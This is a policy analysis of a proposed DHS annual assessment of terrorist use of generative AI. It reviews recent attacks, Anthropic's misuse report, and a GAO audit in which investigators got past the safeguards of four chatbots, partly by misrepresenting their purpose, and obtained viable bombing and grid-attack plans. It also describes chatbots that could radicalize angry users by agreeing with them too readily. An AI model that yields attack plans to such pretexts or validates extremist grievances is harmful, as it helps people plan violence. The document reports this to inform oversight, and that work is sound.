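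### From propaganda to recruits

No witness at the hearing offered a measurement of AI's effect on recruitment, and one would be hard to produce. A researcher would need to find recruits who had seen AI-made material and have some reason to think that ordinary material would not have worked on them.

Pfluger told the hearing that between April 2021 and January 2025 prosecutors had brought more than 50 indictments against people who had supported foreign terrorist organizations or tried to attack on their behalf, and that terrorist media had radicalized almost all of those people. If so, propaganda matters a great deal, but he did not say that AI had produced any of it, and the period begins about two years before Broekaert and Clarke saw Islamic State supporters using AI images.

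Braddock, by contrast, told the subcommittee that straightforward propaganda from a well-defined group plays only a limited part in radicalizing Americans to violence. More often, he said, people assemble their views from material they look for and material that algorithms recommend. The two accounts may describe different people. Pfluger was counting those charged over links to FTOs, who would naturally have seen the groups' propaganda, while Braddock was speaking of extremists in general. If Braddock is right about extremists in general, giving ISIS better video tools would have a limited effect on violence in the United States.

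The supporters' best reply is that minor gains in efficiency can have large effects over time. Broekaert and Clarke give this warning, even though they expect AI to make propaganda only moderately more dangerous. The claim is plausible, but so far it is a prediction.

### The New Orleans attack

Supporters most often cite the attack of January 1, 2025, in which Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a rented pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. The FBI told the committee that ISIS had inspired Jabbar but that the bureau had found no evidence that the group directed him. He had declared his support for the group in Facebook videos.

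Nothing in the accounts given to Congress suggests that AI helped radicalize the New Orleans attacker. In discussing the technology he used, Broekaert and Clarke mention an online rental service, the electric truck and the smart glasses with which he scouted the French Quarter. Like Speaker Johnson, Pfluger blamed terrorist propaganda for the attack, but he did not say that AI had made any of it.

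Zelin's testimony suggests that the propaganda may have been quite old. He compared the attack with a November 2016 article in *Rumiyah*, an Islamic State magazine, which recommended large vehicles, crowded pedestrian streets and a public declaration of allegiance. The match is close, although Zelin did not show that Jabbar had read the article. It appeared six years before ChatGPT, and Zelin complained that such material was still online. On the public evidence, there would have been no reason to mention Jabbar in the kind of assessment the bill requires.

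### Chatbots as recruiters

A chatbot could affect recruitment by talking with potential recruits, which more videos would not do. Gartenstein-Ross told members that online recruiters look for people who seem susceptible and build relationships with them. Recruiters have limited time, but a chatbot can talk to thousands of lonely people at once. Byman and Subrahmanian think radicalization through conversation may be AI's most important social effect on terrorism, because a chatbot can answer a person's doubts, validate grievances and encourage commitment over months.

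An extremist would not need to get past ChatGPT's safeguards to build an extremist chatbot. In May 2026, Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted 368,944 text-generation models that anyone could download and potentially adapt. Models are therefore easy to find, but this figure doesn't measure how many extremists have used one. At least one extremist chatbot has existed. Katz mentions a Hitler character on Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

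Broekaert and Clarke have also written about chatbots radicalizing lone actors. A terrorist group may not need to build the chatbot, since an ordinary commercial one that agrees too readily with an angry user could have a similar effect. Researchers can collect propaganda videos from public channels, but usually only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can see these conversations.

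## AI in attack planning, and what an annual report would add

After an attack, police sometimes find chatbot conversations on the attacker's phone or computer. These conversations are some of the best public evidence that people planning violence in the United States have asked AI for help.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On January 1, 2025, hours after the New Orleans attack, an Army Special Forces soldier named Matthew Livelsberger blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Las Vegas police found that he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning, including some about explosives. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of on US soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that its chatbot had given him information already available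 online and had warned him against illegal activity. The police account doesn't establish that he would have failed without ChatGPT, and a soldier with his training had other ways to learn.

That May, Guy Edward Bartkus died setting off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI called the bombing terrorism. In a criminal complaint against a man accused of supplying Bartkus with materials, federal investigators wrote that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Again, they did not show that the attack depended on the answers.

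The evidence is less settled for the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The suspect allegedly talked to ChatGPT about plans for a campus attack beforehand, according to a news article posted by the House Homeland Security Committee, and Florida's attorney general has expanded an investigation of OpenAI. The article also describes a demonstration that showed members of Congress how people can get information from AI tools about bombing the Capitol or committing a mass shooting. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, left worried that "the wrong person" would get hold of such a tool.

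### What Anthropic found on its own platform

AI companies can see attempts that never reach the police. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

In a new category of misuse, people had tried to use Claude to write software for designing and developing conventional weapons, including missiles, armed drones and bombs. Anthropic detailed three such cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic did not name the group in Yemen, but the newspaper concluded from the context that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of the country's north. The State Department designated the Houthis as a foreign terrorist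 organization in March 2025. If the newspaper is right, a designated terrorist group tried to develop weapons with a commercial American model. Pfluger's subcommittee heard no example like this in 2025.

Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes another case, in which an operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target US naval forces. If Iran's Revolutionary Guard was responsible, this might also count as terrorist use, because the Guard is an FTO. But targeting another country's warships is closer to ordinary warfare than to what most people mean by terrorism.

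The biological cases are harder to interpret. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development." According to Combs (2026), in *Anthropic says its models were misused for biological weapons research*, one of them wanted help with a grant application to study a mosquito-borne virus, and an institutional affiliation concerned Anthropic. Many legitimate researchers study such viruses, so the affiliation matters a great deal. Anthropic also said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons, as quoted by Zimmermann (2026) in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*. If so, the companies had published no earlier cases to compare with these.

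Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the report and warns that they "aren't typical misuse," so the report shouldn't be treated as a survey. It sorted the cases into seven areas of harm, which don't include terrorism. Its list of the kinds of actor involved doesn't mention terrorist groups either, so the newspaper had to work out the Yemeni case for itself. OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of misuse, but each company picks its own cases and categories.

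Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift," meaning how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it. Its clearest examples are in hacking. In one, a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims. A year earlier, in the company's view, that campaign would have required many skilled people. There is no comparable public estimate for the bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs.

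### The GAO tests

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, 2026, examines what a malicious user could get from ordinary chatbots. GAO conducted the audit from December 2025 to October 2026 and did the testing in the spring. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario.

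All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards responded at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them every time. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them viable. GAO labels the platforms only as A to D in its results, so readers can't tell which results came from which company's product.

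Mascaro reported that investigators who visited the sites found that one plan had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked a physical obstacle. GAO also cautions that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms' contribution was to assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. It adds that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The second caution is important because GAO's testers were professionals who had access to experts and knew from the start what a usable plan should contain. Someone without that knowledge or help might give up at the first refusal or fail to notice the misplaced roads. GAO's summary of its method also mentions no comparison group using only a search engine, so the estimate of weeks or months saved was not measured against one. But the study does show that the safeguards on all four products could fail against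 a determined user.

In its letter to GAO, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, though it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. That is a fair point, since a newer model may have better safeguards, but it may also write a better attack plan if someone gets past them.

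Another test, by Tech Against Terrorism, gave less uniform results. Three in five AI models failed it, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* in October 2026. Both tests show what models will produce when asked, but not how many terrorists have asked or whether any acted on the answer.

### Which cases DHS would have to analyze

Most of this evidence involves neither propaganda and recruitment nor CBRN weapons, the two uses that DHS would have to analyze.

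| Case | Reported use of AI | Would DHS have to analyze it? |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | Planning, questions about explosives | No |
| Palm Springs bombing | Research on explosives | No |
| Florida State shooting | Alleged discussion of plans | No |
| Weapons cases in China and Russia | Software for conventional weapons | No |
| Weapons case in Yemen | Software for conventional weapons | No, unless it concerned CBRN weapons |
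| Operation linked to Iran | Targeting naval forces | No |
| Biological research | Work that could support weapons | Perhaps |
| GAO and Tech Against Terrorism tests | Testing by investigators and researchers | No, because nobody was planning an attack |

The biological cases come closest to what the bill covers, because the scientists are individuals and the bill includes an "individual" who uses AI to become better able to develop a biological weapon. But the assessment is about terrorism, and a scientist working for a government weapons program would not obviously be a terrorist. DHS could reasonably leave out all of these cases unless it had evidence that someone meant to carry out or assist a terrorist attack.

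The Yemeni case is the most awkward for the bill's supporters. The bill is about FTOs, and this case apparently involves one using generative AI to get better weapons, yet DHS could comply without examining it. DHS also wouldn't have to examine it if ISIS copied GAO's exercise and got a bombing plan from each of the four platforms.

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first assessment would start with incidents from 2026, so it wouldn't have to cover the Las Vegas, Palm Springs or Florida State attacks even if Congress added conventional attacks to the list. DHS could still mention them as background.

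### What an annual report would add

The best argument for the bill is that nobody brings this material together in public. A reader who wants to know how terrorists use AI has to combine police briefings, court papers, company reports and newspaper articles, which all use different definitions. DHS could describe the same kinds of incident every year and show whether they were becoming more common or more serious. This argument is partly an inference from Pfluger's complaint that the problem is poorly understood, which he repeated in the March 2026 letter covered by Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

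Outsiders can only guess whether the group in Yemen was the Houthis and whether the software worked. DHS might also be able to answer these questions in an official report, even if only in the classified annex.

Requiring other agencies to share information should help here, because the FBI often holds the evidence from an attacker's devices. But the House Committee on Homeland Security did not explain in its report what information agencies are failing to share now, so it is hard to judge how much difference the requirement would make.

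The easiest argument for the bill is its low cost, less than $500,000 over five years. At that price, even a mediocre assessment might be worth having, as long as nobody mistook it for a complete one.

Nobody spoke against the bill on the House floor, so the objections below are inferences from its text and later events. Supporters have not had to answer them in debate.

Timing is an obvious weakness of an annual report. Anthropic published its report in September 2026, within weeks of the latest activity it covered. If the bill became law on December 15, 2026, DHS could publish its account of that year about 15 months later. GAO published its results roughly half a year after testing, and Google could already object that the models were out of date. Delay does less harm to a count of incidents over several years than to a warning about a particular product, so an annual assessment would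 be better for showing trends than for helping police decide what to look for next month.

A more serious problem is that AI companies would not have to give DHS anything. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate," so some information already reaches the government, but the company decides what is appropriate. If DHS relied on voluntary disclosure, the company that looked hardest for misuse could appear to have the most dangerous product because it would have more to report. DHS could warn readers about this but could not correct the figures. Even if companies were legally required to report misuse, they would miss people who run downloaded models on their own computers, where developers can't see the conversations.

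Pfluger seems aware of the gap. In his March letter, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, he asked GAO to examine how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to detect and limit terrorist use of AI. His bill would not require DHS to study this. GAO told MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, that it had accepted the request but could not begin until staff finished other work. The study released in November responded to a separate request from Hassan.

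A GAO review would overlap with the first DHS assessment, but it would still be useful to have both. GAO would examine the agencies from outside, probably once, while DHS would report every year on a threat it is responsible for countering.

Overlap with DHS's own reports is more of a concern. The department has published a yearly Homeland Threat Assessment that covers terrorism and other threats, and in 2024 it issued a report on AI and CBRN weapons. H.R. 1736 allows DHS to draw on its "existing products," which would save work but could also let it meet the requirement by repeating earlier material. A separate requirement would at least stop DHS from dropping the subject in a year when other threats seemed more urgent.

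The House Committee on Homeland Security found that the bill would not establish or reauthorize a program "known to be duplicative of another Federal program." House rules call for this kind of finding in committee reports, and this one is a single sentence about programs. The committee did not compare the proposed assessment with anything DHS already publishes, so the assessment could still repeat much of that material.

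It is harder to say whether DHS has enough staff for the work. The cuts to its civil rights office are weak evidence about its intelligence analysts, who would presumably write most of the assessment. But the bill provides no money to hire more analysts, and reviewing fusion center reports, consulting other agencies and preparing public and classified versions would take time from other work.

### Hassan's approach

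Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate committee holding both bills, has relied more on tests and direct questions. She requested the GAO study as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee. According to Mascaro, she told reporters on the day the study came out, "We need to act now," and said her planned hearing on AI would also look at ways to improve safety.

In April 2026 she also asked four firms that sell AI voice cloning what they were doing to keep scammers from exploiting it, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). After a China-linked group used Claude in a hacking campaign, she and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They asked whether the White House knew of similar incidents and how he planned to work with AI companies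 to limit misuse, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

Senator Hassan's legislative proposals go beyond reporting. Her office has promoted competitions that would reward advances in AI security and in understanding how advanced models make decisions. The office says she helped introduce an earlier bill to reduce extreme risks from AI, such as chemical, biological and cyberattacks by foreign adversaries.

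Hassan's methods can be much faster than an annual assessment. A Senate committee can also call executives to testify and subpoena documents, powers that H.R. 1736 would not give DHS. A test can also expose a weakness before a terrorist uses it. But hearings depend on the chair's interest, and companies' replies to letters cover only what the senator asked. Neither would give Congress a regular record of what terrorists had done.

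The two approaches could easily work together. A DHS assessment might show Hassan's committee which incidents to investigate, and the committee could then ask companies for details DHS had been unable to get. Mascaro's account of her plans doesn't mention either version of the bill. If she takes up the idea, she would have reason to widen it, because all four plans GAO obtained for the study she commissioned were for attacks with conventional weapons.
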